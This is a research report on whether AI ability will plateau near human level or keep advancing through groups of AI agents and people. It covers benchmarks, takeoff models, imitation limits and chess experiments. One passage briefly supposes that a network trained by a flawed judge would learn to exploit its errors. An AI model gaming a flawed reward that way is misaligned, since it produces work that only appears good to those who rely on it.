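# Will AI progress stop near human level, or continue through groups of AI agents and people?

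## The two claims and the terms they use

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or ASI, is an AI system, or a group of them, that outperforms large organised groups of human experts on nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers have tried to forecast human-level AI for about as long as the field has existed, often badly. In the 1970s Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. People also disagree about what happens after AI reaches that level. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines and so come to far exceed human intelligence, and many later forecasts follow his outline. Some people expect AI to reach roughly human ability and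 then improve little. Others expect further progress, but mainly from many AI systems working together and with people, and much less from one far more intelligent system.

Human-level AI and superintelligence are far apart. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines human-level AI as matching the ability of the median person. Under its definition, a superintelligence must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and must finish at least ten times sooner. A system that only matched human experts in every field would fall between the two. AI could therefore stop at several quite different levels of ability that someone would call "near human level".

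### Wording the claims so that they could turn out false

In conversation both views are hard to refute, because "improve little" has no size and "mainly" has no comparison. Tighter versions look like this.

The *plateau claim* is that once a single AI system is about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks, the best single systems will improve little for at least five years, even though developers keep adding computing power and research effort.

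The *group claim* is that after that point, most further gains in what AI can accomplish come from groups of AI agents working with human problem solvers, not from better single systems.

The machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) argues in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* for very wide error bars in both directions, and calls a plateau possible over a span of five years. The plateau claim would be false if, within those five years, one system working alone rose from the level of a typical person to that of leading experts on most tasks. The claim also assumes that efforts to advance AI continue. If governments or companies held AI back, as OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes with its "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, ability might level off without anyone learning whether it could have gone higher.

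Testing the group claim takes two comparisons. The first is between the group and a single system with the same total computing power. If the single system does as well, the group's gain came from computing power rather than grouping. The second is between the group with people and the same group without them. If the agents do just as well without people, the claim is right about groups but wrong about what people contribute.

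Both comparisons depend on distinguishing one system from several. A single system is one running copy of a model, together with its tools, however long it works on an answer. A group is two or more copies, or different models, that divide work, exchange results or check one another. Without this distinction, the group claim would be nearly true by definition, because companies already run many copies of each model in parallel, and Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies.

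### How developers make a current model

Today's leading systems are large language models: neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers train in stages.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous body of mostly human-written text, split into word fragments called tokens. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, the penalty is −log p, which is about 0.69 for p = 0.5 and about 4.6 for p = 0.01. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average penalty. Raising e to the power of that average gives the model's perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and has published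 its own figures over time. Pretraining rewards the prediction of text that people wrote, which is a reason to suspect that the model's ability can't exceed theirs.

The suspicion is weaker for reinforcement learning, the next stage of training. Developers give the model problems to solve, typically ones with checkable answers such as mathematics or programming, and adjust its parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Nobody has to write the solutions first. Carlini describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 this way. It had an earlier model, V3, attempt hard problems, then trained it towards what it had done when the answer was right and away from what it had done when the answer was wrong. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the stages after pretraining, often built on artificial reinforcement-learning tasks, have started to match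 and overtake pretraining in the computing power they use.

Developers can also use extra computation when the model answers. The model writes out a long chain of intermediate reasoning, or it produces many candidate answers and a search procedure picks among them. Its parameters don't change during this process, so it retains nothing from the work unless developers train it again. Genewein and colleagues think performance plateaus fairly quickly as computation per answer increases. They also describe a relatively broad consensus that current methods will not reach human-level AI without additions, such as the ability to keep learning after release.

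An agent is a model that works in a loop. Someone sets a goal, the model picks an action (running a program, searching the web, editing a file), software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model picks the next action, perhaps hundreds of times. A human–AI group consists of agents and people who each do part of the work on the same problem. A person who types one request and reads the answer is using the system but isn't part of such a group.

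### Effective compute, recursive improvement and takeoff speed

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. An algorithm that needs a third of the computation for the same result has the same effect as tripling the hardware. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10 while warning that each factor is uncertain. Ten years at that pace would multiply effective compute by ten billion. However, effective compute is an input to AI ability, not a measure of it. If each further step in ability requires ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold yearly growth produces only one step a year.

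Recursive improvement is AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three channels. AI can write better code and designs for its successors, including chip designs. It can produce better training data, when developers distil a model's best work into the next model. And agents can specialise, which frees resources for more agents and finer specialisation. Only this third channel depends on groups. Genewein and colleagues also note that specialisation in current groups is often superficial, and that the gains tend to come from agents working in parallel.

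Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from human level to far beyond it. Forecasts range from months to decades, and simple growth equations show why. If ability, A, grows in proportion to itself (dA/dt = kA), each doubling takes the same time. If recursive improvement makes the growth rate rise with ability, for example dA/dt = kA², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at the finite time 1/(kA₀), where A₀ is the starting value. Real systems meet shortages and delays well before that, which usually bend the curve into an S. The early stretches of these curves look much alike, which makes it hard for forecasters to tell them apart.

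The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book on the subject, and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, summarizes each in a phrase. Speed superintelligence is like a faster human, collective superintelligence is like a group of humans, and quality superintelligence does what humans cannot. The plateau claim is that no single system will reach the quality form. Once a human-level system exists, better hardware can make it run faster, but doing a typical person's work in a tenth of the time does not make it able to do an expert's. A gain in speed alone is therefore consistent with the plateau claim. The group claim is that progress will continue through the collective form, with people remaining useful members.

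### Four positions

Under a **hard plateau**, ability levels off near human level for both single systems and groups. Carlini gives three reasons progress might level off, though he doesn't commit to that view. Training data may run out, funding may run out, or the transformer (the network design behind current models) may have a hard limit, as an earlier technique called the support vector machine did. He compares this to the American space programme, which put people on the Moon within eleven years of NASA's founding but, after its funding fell, did not do so again for five decades. These reasons don't show that the limit would be near human level, which needs a separate argument, most plausibly the one about human training data.

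A **soft cap** is a level past which further improvement is possible but much harder. Carlini expects something closer to this. He still believes that something fundamental will get in the way of exponential growth, though he has "no earthly idea" what it will be. One of his candidates is a soft limit that only a new architecture or training method would lift. The philosopher David Thorstad holds a related view, as he doubts that self-accelerating growth could last. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that output per researcher tends to fall as a field matures, which also fits a soft cap.

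Genewein and colleagues take seriously the possibility of a **plateau of single systems with continued growth of groups**. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, has proposed an "abstraction barrier", meaning that models trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones from raw data. This could cap each running copy at human level. Effective compute would still grow, however, and developers could run millions of copies that divide problems among themselves as companies and research fields do. Genewein and colleagues therefore do not expect a plateau near human level, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives". In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) put even more weight on groups. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, and they insist that people stay inside the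 groups.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, expects **continued growth of single systems**. He argues that people can learn only a small part of what is learnable. No one can recognise a face from DNA or tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, but narrow AI programs had begun to do such tasks by 2020. On this view, human ability is one point on a long scale, and nothing about it would make a machine stop there. He expects people in mixed teams to become a "useless bottleneck". He also concludes that takeoff must be fast, but this deserves less weight because it follows from his definition of AGI rather than from evidence about machines. He defines AGI as a system that can learn anything learnable, which already makes it superintelligent. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also expects single models to keep improving. According to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving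 'new renaissance'* (2026), he told an audience in December that his company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, though he has those models to sell.

The plateau claim and the group claim are independent, as every combination of answers describes a possible world:

| | Plateau claim true | Plateau claim false |
|---|---|---|
| **Group claim true** | Single systems stall; agents and people together go on advancing | Single systems improve, and groups with people add more still |
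| **Group claim false** | Nothing advances much, or groups of agents advance without people | Better single systems account for most of the progress |

Evans and colleagues fit the upper right cell as well as the upper left, because their argument does not require single models to stop improving. Yampolskiy fits the lower right. A soft cap can fall in any column or row, depending on how much harder further progress becomes. Whether one claim is true does affect how likely the other is. If single systems stall, any further progress has to come from somewhere else, most likely from groups, but there may be no further progress.

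### Where AI stands at the end of 2026

People disagree about whether the five years have started. OpenAI declared the beginning of the "AGI era" when it released its model GPT-6 Astra in September, according to International Business Times's *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026), while Genewein and colleagues still describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released new flagship models within ten days in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859, which he had developed with the company's model Claude. Two organisations that maintain proof-checking software certified the proof a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm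 Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge said that he steered the project towards a promising approach and that Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Supporters of single-system growth and supporters of human–AI groups can both cite this result as evidence.

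Other signs point to slower progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares prominent forecasts with OpenAI's data on its own research work. In that data, the length of task that AI completes with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. Deliberate restraint also makes the record harder to interpret, because a flat stretch in 2027 could come from developers' decisions to pause or delay work as easily as from a limit on what AI can do. OpenAI confirms that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a news digest, lists a November Ars Technica report that Anthropic is delaying the training of its next model over concerns about safety and self-improvement.

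### The order of the steps

This report starts with measurement, because showing that AI has stopped near human level, or passed it, requires a scale that extends above people. It then covers the arguments for a ceiling, which depend on whether human training data limits AI to human ability and whether the tasks themselves leave room above human performance. Fields in which AI has already overtaken people provide a check on both. The next question is whether research can keep improving AI when each advance is harder to find than the last. For the group claim, the report covers the argument that intelligence grows through groups, then measurements of what additional agents add to a single agent and what people add to AI systems. The forecast of timing and speed and the verdict on the two claims come last because they depend on all of these answers.

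## Choosing a measure of human level and of what lies beyond it

"Human level" could mean the ability of a typical person, an expert, the best person alive, a team of experts, or all of humanity with its tools. An AI system might reach one of these levels years before the next.

The typical person is the natural starting point for testing the plateau claim, because testers can recruit typical people in large numbers. But a typical person can't do most specialised work. Someone who never learned Finnish scores zero at translating it, and a system that beats them may still translate badly. Comparing the system with an expert avoids this problem and is more useful to an employer deciding what work to give to AI. The best person alive shows the most that any individual has been able to do, so a system that does better proves that human ability is not a ceiling for that task. A team of experts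 is a fairer comparison for software that can run in thousands of copies. Humanity with its tools is the most demanding comparison, and the most relevant to whether people still have anything to contribute.

### Levels based on percentiles

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) turned several of these comparisons into a scale. The scale rates how well a system performs and separately classifies the system as narrow (built for a clearly defined set of tasks) or general.

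| Level | Bar | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold |

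A general system reaches a level when it performs at least that well on most cognitive tasks, including tasks such as learning a new skill. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed the leading language models at Level 1. They use the term superintelligence only for a general system at Level 5.

From Level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. A test of English writing, for example, would compare the system with people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes "median" ambiguous. Genewein and colleagues define AGI by the median human and equate it with Competent AGI, but in the Finnish example the median score among all adults is zero, while the median skilled adult can translate. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who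 have at least an upper secondary education. Of these groups, that sample comes closest to the "typical person" of the plateau claim.

Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong in the test and what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. In *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), Majumdar argues that "AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. He shows that even small changes in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as an AGI. For example, if the pass mark is 90% and a system passes 90 tasks out of 100, adding one task that it fails lowers its score to 89.1%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object to sorting systems into only "narrow" and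 "general". They propose five levels of breadth, the highest of which covers the whole range of human cognitive tasks.

### DeepMind's bar for superintelligence

A group of experts can outperform every one of its members, so Genewein and colleagues set the standard for superintelligence above the best individual. Their standard is a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of experts, about the size of an entire research field or a large corporation, with ten years and 2010 technology. The group is judged by the best result it could achieve, whether one member finds it or thousands do.

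Limiting the comparison group to 2010 technology keeps the standard fixed. People become more capable as their technology and education improve, so matching people who use the latest tools gets harder every year. In the extreme case, people could match any superintelligence by building one and letting it do the task. A group limited to 2010 technology could not do that within ten years. But nobody can assemble such a group. Testers could compare a system with what real research fields achieved after 2010, but if a model was trained on later text, its training data may include the answers.

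Limiting people to tools from a past date doesn't suit every comparison with AI. Morris and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. To find out whether it is safe enough, testers should compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids. Burnell and colleagues want human participants to have the same tools as the AI system. To track whether AI is still improving, though, testers have to keep the tools the same from one test to the next and exclude the system under test. A person who is allowed to consult the system can copy its answers, so the system would rarely beat that person on anything except speed.

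Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is superintelligent when it performs virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. They rejected it, partly because it could set a much higher bar than their own definition if people can use AI to extend their abilities far into the superintelligent range. They also thought it could mislead, because even if people could add no useful thinking, they would still be needed to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile. However, the group claim requires almost exactly this comparison of performance with and without people.

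### The Legg–Hutter score

All of these bars compare AI with people. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) offers a measure that does not. Its starting point is that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. The score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, meaning anything that chooses its next action from what has happened so far.
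- μ is an environment, such as a game or a job, that returns observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it.
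- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about one millionth.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score.

Under these weights, agents score higher if they prefer simple explanations, as people do when they continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. The weights also lower the scores of specialists. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it excels in one complex environment, which has a small weight, and does badly almost everywhere else. A simple program that records which actions led to reward after which observations would score higher.

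AIXI, an agent that Hutter defined mathematically, achieves the highest possible weighted average score, though it does not win in every environment. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and assigns simpler ones higher probabilities. After each observation, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, then picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward across all the hypotheses. It explores only where the information is likely to increase later reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general. Programs can only approximate AIXI and the score, which is why Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that building a practical test from the score is not straightforward.

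Genewein and colleagues take from this theory the idea that intelligence is a continuum with AIXI at its end. With ideal algorithms, the score rises smoothly as computing power grows, and nothing in the formula marks human level as special. This is a good reason to think that intelligence itself has no natural stopping place at human level. But it is weak evidence that developers can get past that level, because a particular way of building AI could still stall there, for instance if its training data limited it. The theory also doesn't imply that progress will be fast. Genewein and colleagues note that for brute-force approximations of AIXI, steady gains in the score require computing power to grow very rapidly, which is what a soft cap would look like.

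The choice of weights is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to simplicity used to justify the weights. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that one can also doubt whether an average over all computable worlds matters much for usefulness in ours. Restricting the score to tasks that interest people would help, but a strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. Nobody can calculate a person's score, so locating human level still requires comparisons with people.

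### Whether "human scale" means anything

Evans and colleagues think these comparisons start from a confusion about what "human scale" means, because human intelligence already belongs to groups. They describe a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy, so the accounting system was, in effect, more intelligent than he was. A modern adult who takes a test alone also relies on language, arithmetic and schooling that earlier people developed. Majumdar objects that people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and that even a fixed baseline would not define generality, since people routinely fail at tasks that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic.

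A fixed comparison group solves part of this problem. Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and AI systems the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, and reporting what percentage of the people each system outperforms. Whether a system beats 80% of these adults on these tasks doesn't depend on where the adults got their abilities. The education requirement also sets a rough minimum for how much inherited knowledge each participant brings. This is enough for the plateau claim, which only requires a reference point that stays the same between tests.

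But Evans and colleagues are right to object to the common inference from "matches one adult" to "matches human intelligence". One adult alone in a test room can do only a small part of what people do together. Comparing AI with a fixed group of individuals doesn't close that gap, so it should also be compared with teams.

### Uneven ability

Evans and colleagues also deny that intelligence is a single quantity, and here the evidence supports them. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing outputs such as speech and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. They rank each system against the human sample separately on each faculty. An overall average would hide serious weaknesses. A system at the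 99th percentile on nine faculties and the 10th on learning would average about the 90th, yet it would probably fail at ordinary jobs that people learn in a few weeks.

Real systems have such uneven profiles. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) gave GPT-4 an overall score of 27% and GPT-5 57%, and found that strengths can disguise weaknesses, as when a system looks up documents to make up for poor memory. GPT-5 is now well behind the leading models, but newer models also have uneven abilities. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), the two Gemini 3 models scored highest overall, but the order of strengths was largely the same for every system. Language, social cognition and knowledge of facts were among the strongest abilities, while planning actions and object permanence (understanding that things still exist when out of sight) were among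 the weakest.

A system whose weakest abilities have just reached the typical person's level will therefore be far above that level in others, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks. AI may never be at human level in every ability at once. During a plateau, weak abilities could stay weak while strong ones keep improving, and an average across abilities would then show slow progress.

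### A worked example

Suppose a system beats the median person on 90% of tasks, the best expert on 30% and a team of experts on 5%, and loses on the remaining tasks in each comparison.

| Measure | Result | What it confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Median person | Ahead on 90% | Human-level AI, if 90% counts as "most" |
| 90th percentile of skilled adults | Ahead on somewhere between 30% and 90% | Nothing until someone tests it |
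| Best expert | Ahead on 30% | Superhuman ability on some tasks, but not in general |
| Expert team | Ahead on 5% | That it is not superintelligent |
| System with and without people | People can improve on up to 95% | That people are not obsolete |
| Legg–Hutter score | No figure | Nothing |

The fifth row assumes that people working with the system would recognise when their own answer was better and use it. Experiments on human–AI groups have to check this. The first row does not show how the system's failures are spread across faculties. Suppose there are ten tasks for each of the ten faculties, and the system fails ten tasks in total. If it fails one in each faculty, it is probably above the median on all of them. If all ten failures are in learning, it has a severe weakness, and under the approach of Burnell and colleagues it would not match the typical person in every faculty.

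Nothing in the table confirms the plateau claim or the group claim, because both are about change over time. Suppose that five years later the best single system beats the median person on 95% of the same tasks, the best expert on 70% and the team on 15%. It could gain at most ten points against the median person, so its gain of five looks like a plateau. Benchmarks that reach their maximum score mislead in the same way. Measured against the best expert, the system has more than doubled its share and now wins on most tasks, so the plateau claim is false.

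Suppose instead that the single system stays at 90%, 30% and 5%, while a group of its copies working with people reaches 95%, 70% and 40%. The plateau claim holds for those five years. The group claim gains support only if a single system with the same total computing power does worse than the group and the copies do worse without the people.

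## Testing whether human training data limits AI to human ability

The suspicion that models trained on human text can't outdo people has led to several arguments about where AI progress will slow. These arguments put the limit at different levels of ability. Some of the clearest tests of them come from chess, where every player and program can have a numerical rating.

### The imitation argument

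In *On the future of language models*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2023) argues that models trained on human text have been approaching a fixed target. Each new model better approximates what ideal machine learning could extract from all existing text. That ideal in turn approximates the distribution that human writing comes from, meaning everything people might write and how likely they are to write it. Better training moves a model closer to this target but not beyond it. Cotton-Barratt therefore calls it a mistake in principle to extend the rapid trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 into the far-superhuman range, as people often do. He expects progress to slow somewhere near peak human performance, after which developers would need other methods to go further.

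Körber, Wehrli and Irrgang (2024), in *How to Measure the Intelligence of Large Language Models?*, distinguish how much a model knows from how well it reasons. A model trained on everything anyone has ever written, said or thought would hold all human knowledge and might outsmart every person who ever lived. But they argue that its reasoning would stay on a scale comparable with ours, because all its training data came from human minds. Similarly, a perfect model of songbirds' language would have difficulty explaining the theory of relativity.

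Both versions of the imitation argument put the ceiling near the best human work, well above the typical person's. The training text includes the writing of experts in every field, so a model could rise from the level of a typical adult to that of leading experts just by imitating better. If that happened within five years, the plateau claim would be false. At most, then, the imitation argument supports a plateau higher than the one claimed.

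The comparison with songbirds also overlooks that human text, unlike birdsong, is full of data that human intelligence did not produce, such as the records in astronomical tables. A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post gives the example of a model trained on weather station readings. It would learn to predict them with an accuracy that doesn't depend on how well people can predict them. The same holds for server logs and DNA sequences. The imitation argument applies in full only to text that came entirely from human judgement.

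### Why predicting text can be harder than writing it

Predicting text can take more ability than writing it, even when people composed the text themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, asks readers to imagine a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Whoever wrote "8633, 89, 97" only had to multiply. To predict what follows 8633, a model has to factor it, which is much harder than multiplying when the numbers are large. Similarly, researchers can run an experiment and copy the result into a paper, but a model has to predict how the experiment would turn out.

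So the training task has no ceiling at human level, but training won't necessarily get a model past that level. For primes with hundreds of digits, a model will spread its probability over the possible answers and accept the penalty. Such lines make up a tiny share of all text, and a model can reduce its average penalty with far less computing power by learning facts, grammar and style. Yudkowsky's argument shows that imitation need not stop at human level, but it doesn't show how much computing power it would take to go further.

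Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a more direct suggestion in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that to predict people well, a model has to learn what produces their behaviour, including their thoughts, feelings and ideas. Someone could then ask it what a person with much greater insight would do. Although no such person may exist, the model might extrapolate an answer from the people in its training data.

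Research on Maia-2, a chess model, supports part of this. Given a position and a player's rating, Maia-2 predicts the move a person with that rating would make, including mistakes. For *Playing Dumb* (2026), Jiao, Eilender and colleagues collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered when set to the lowest rating but found the best move when set to the highest. They trained simple classifiers to read 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the model's internal states. The classifiers were about 96% accurate whatever rating the model was imitating. Retraining only the final layer, which holds 8.2% of the parameters, raised the share of best moves at ratings below 1200 from 14.4% to 82.8%. A model can evidently hold a strong player's knowledge even when it imitates a weak player.

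However, Maia-2 had learned from the games of both strong and weak players, and it was retrained on moves it already chose when set to its highest rating. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn something from its data without showing it in its play. Sutskever's suggestion also requires extrapolating to players better than anyone in the data.

### Models that outplay everyone they learned from

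A model can sometimes beat all of its sources without any extrapolation of this kind. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on game records from Lichess, an online chess site, using only games by players below a chosen rating. The models learned to predict the next character of a game record without being given the rules or the players' ratings. On rating scales like the one used here, a player with a 400-point rating advantage should score about 91% of the available game points.

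The model that learned from players rated up to 1000 reached about 1450, and the one that learned from players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500. Zhang and colleagues estimated the models' ratings from 300 games per model against three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

The gains appeared only at low *temperature*, a setting that controls how a model chooses among its predictions. At temperature 1, the model picks each move with the probability it predicts for that move. Near temperature 0, it almost always picks the move with the highest probability. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, while the other 60% split evenly among six blunders. A model trained on their games would blunder 60% of the time at temperature 1, as the players did, but would almost always play the best move near temperature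 0.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator at temperature 1 cannot beat its best source if all the sources face the same positions and contribute equally. Its expected score is the average of theirs, (R₁ + … + Rₖ)/k, which can't exceed the largest score in it. Lowering the temperature replaces this averaging with something close to a vote among the sources. In their tests of the 1000-cap model, this improved the chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. Most of the benefit came from avoiding a few serious mistakes.

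The arithmetic of voting shows how large such gains can be. Take 11 judges who answer yes-or-no questions independently, each of whom is right 60% of the time. The majority is right when at least six of them are, which has the probability

Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to k = 11, or about 0.75.

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from 11. With 101 such judges, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, as the following cases show.

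| Eleven judges | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Independent, each right 60% of the time on every question | 75% |
| All give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time | 60% |
| Independent, each right 80% of the time on easy questions and 40% on hard ones, in equal numbers | 62% |
| Independent, each right 40% of the time on every question | 25% |

The third row matters most for progress beyond human level. These judges are also right 60% of the time overall, but voting barely helps them. It makes them almost perfect on the easy questions and less accurate on the hard ones, where most people share the same misconception. Unsolved research problems are likely to resemble the hard questions. Copies of one model also tend to share mistakes, which limits how much voting can improve their answers.

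Shared weaknesses may also explain why the 1500-cap model failed to improve on its sources. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that more than random mistakes separates a 1500 player from a 2000 player. The 1500 player lacks knowledge that voting cannot supply. Consistent with this, in positions common enough to compare, the moves of players rated below 1500 were less varied than those of weaker groups. A later model, described in *CHSM8* (2026), won 163 of 200 games against the 1500-cap model, drew 30 and lost 7, which confirms that voting had not made the 1500-cap model a strong player. Zhang and colleagues caution that a model's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond a human expert's.

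A model that imitates its sources can also outperform them in ways other than voting. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on text about invented facts, written by simulated experts who each knew only some of the facts.

- **Denoising** is the voting effect. With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% correctly, because the experts' errors were scattered over many wrong answers.
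- **Selection** means learning from whoever knows the subject. The model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. It fails on subjects about which uninformed people write more than informed ones.
- **Generalisation** means answering questions that no expert could. One expert might know where a person was born and another the capital of that country, and the model has to name the capital. It managed 34%, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. It exceeded 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step.

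Selection is the main reason one chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky, a range no single person has. Selection makes a model broader than any of its sources, but not better than the best of them in their own field. Generalisation comes closest to what Sutskever hoped for, but its results were much weaker. Abreu and colleagues also say their framework does not capture the discovery of new skills.

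*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI that only imitated human ways of thinking could still run many copies of itself in parallel, and that those copies could exchange information much faster than people do. These advantages would help groups of AI systems even if each copy stayed at human level.

### Copying a skill and discovering one

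Another argument for a soft cap, which doesn't depend on how models learn, is that copying something is much easier than discovering it. A teenager can learn calculus in a year, although it took some of the best mathematicians of the seventeenth century to invent it. Human writing is a compact record of what people have found out about the world, so a model trained on it gets the results without repeating the search. To go beyond that record, AI would have to learn from the world directly, which takes far more data and effort for each new piece of knowledge.

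This is a good reason to expect the pace of progress to change. But the easy copying ends only at the limit of what humanity has written down, which is more than any individual has ever known. People also learn from existing human knowledge, and they have kept making discoveries. Progress beyond what people have written down depends on how quickly AI can discover things. AI has an advantage here, because once one copy has learned a skill, developers can give it to every other copy without teaching each one again. They can also run many copies as researchers, though this costs money, and even a large number may have to wait for data from experiments. Even with a soft cap, progress could therefore range from near-stagnation to rapid growth, depending on how productive AI systems turn out to be at research.

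### Learning without human examples

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go to a superhuman level without training on any human games. It started with only the rules and repeated the following steps.

1. A neural network, whose parameters start out random, looks at a position. It outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win).
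2. Before each move, a search explores hundreds of possible continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly, moves it has rarely tried and moves that have led to good positions so far.
3. The program counts how often the search chose each move. Suppose the network gave move A 50% and move B 10%, but the search finds that A loses a piece four moves later. After 800 simulations, A might have 120 visits and B 600, or 15% and 75%. The program picks its move according to these shares.
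4. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine who won.
5. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p for every position. Here z is the actual result, v is the network's estimate, π is each move's share of the search and p is the network's probability for that move.
6. The improved network guides the next round of games. Its search starts from better guesses, so it finds better moves and supplies better training targets.

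The network in AlphaZero still learns by imitation, but it imitates its own play after a search. That play is stronger than its play without a search, so the target improves as the network does. This method still has limits. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) starts from a network that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project, trained on games of the same kind. When that network plays without a search, it reaches positions that are rare in its training games, so the researchers used further reinforcement learning to improve it beyond imitation.

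The loop depends on step 4. The rules of chess automatically give the correct result of every finished game, including games unlike any that people have played. If a judge with systematic errors decided who won, millions of games would train the network to exploit those errors. Mathematics and programming come closest to chess because software can check formal proofs, and test suites can check much of what a program does. There is no similar check for whether a historical explanation is right or a company's strategy is wise, and the difficulty of scoring such work is one of the main obstacles to AI that improves itself.

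A model can also learn from self-play from the start, because some games have a winner even when the moves are random. On a hard mathematics problem, a model learns nothing until an attempt succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in ten attempts has a 99.9% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, but one that succeeds once in a thousand has only a 6% chance. This helps explain why developers still train models on human text first, which raises the success rate enough for reinforcement learning to have something to reward.

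### Running out of text

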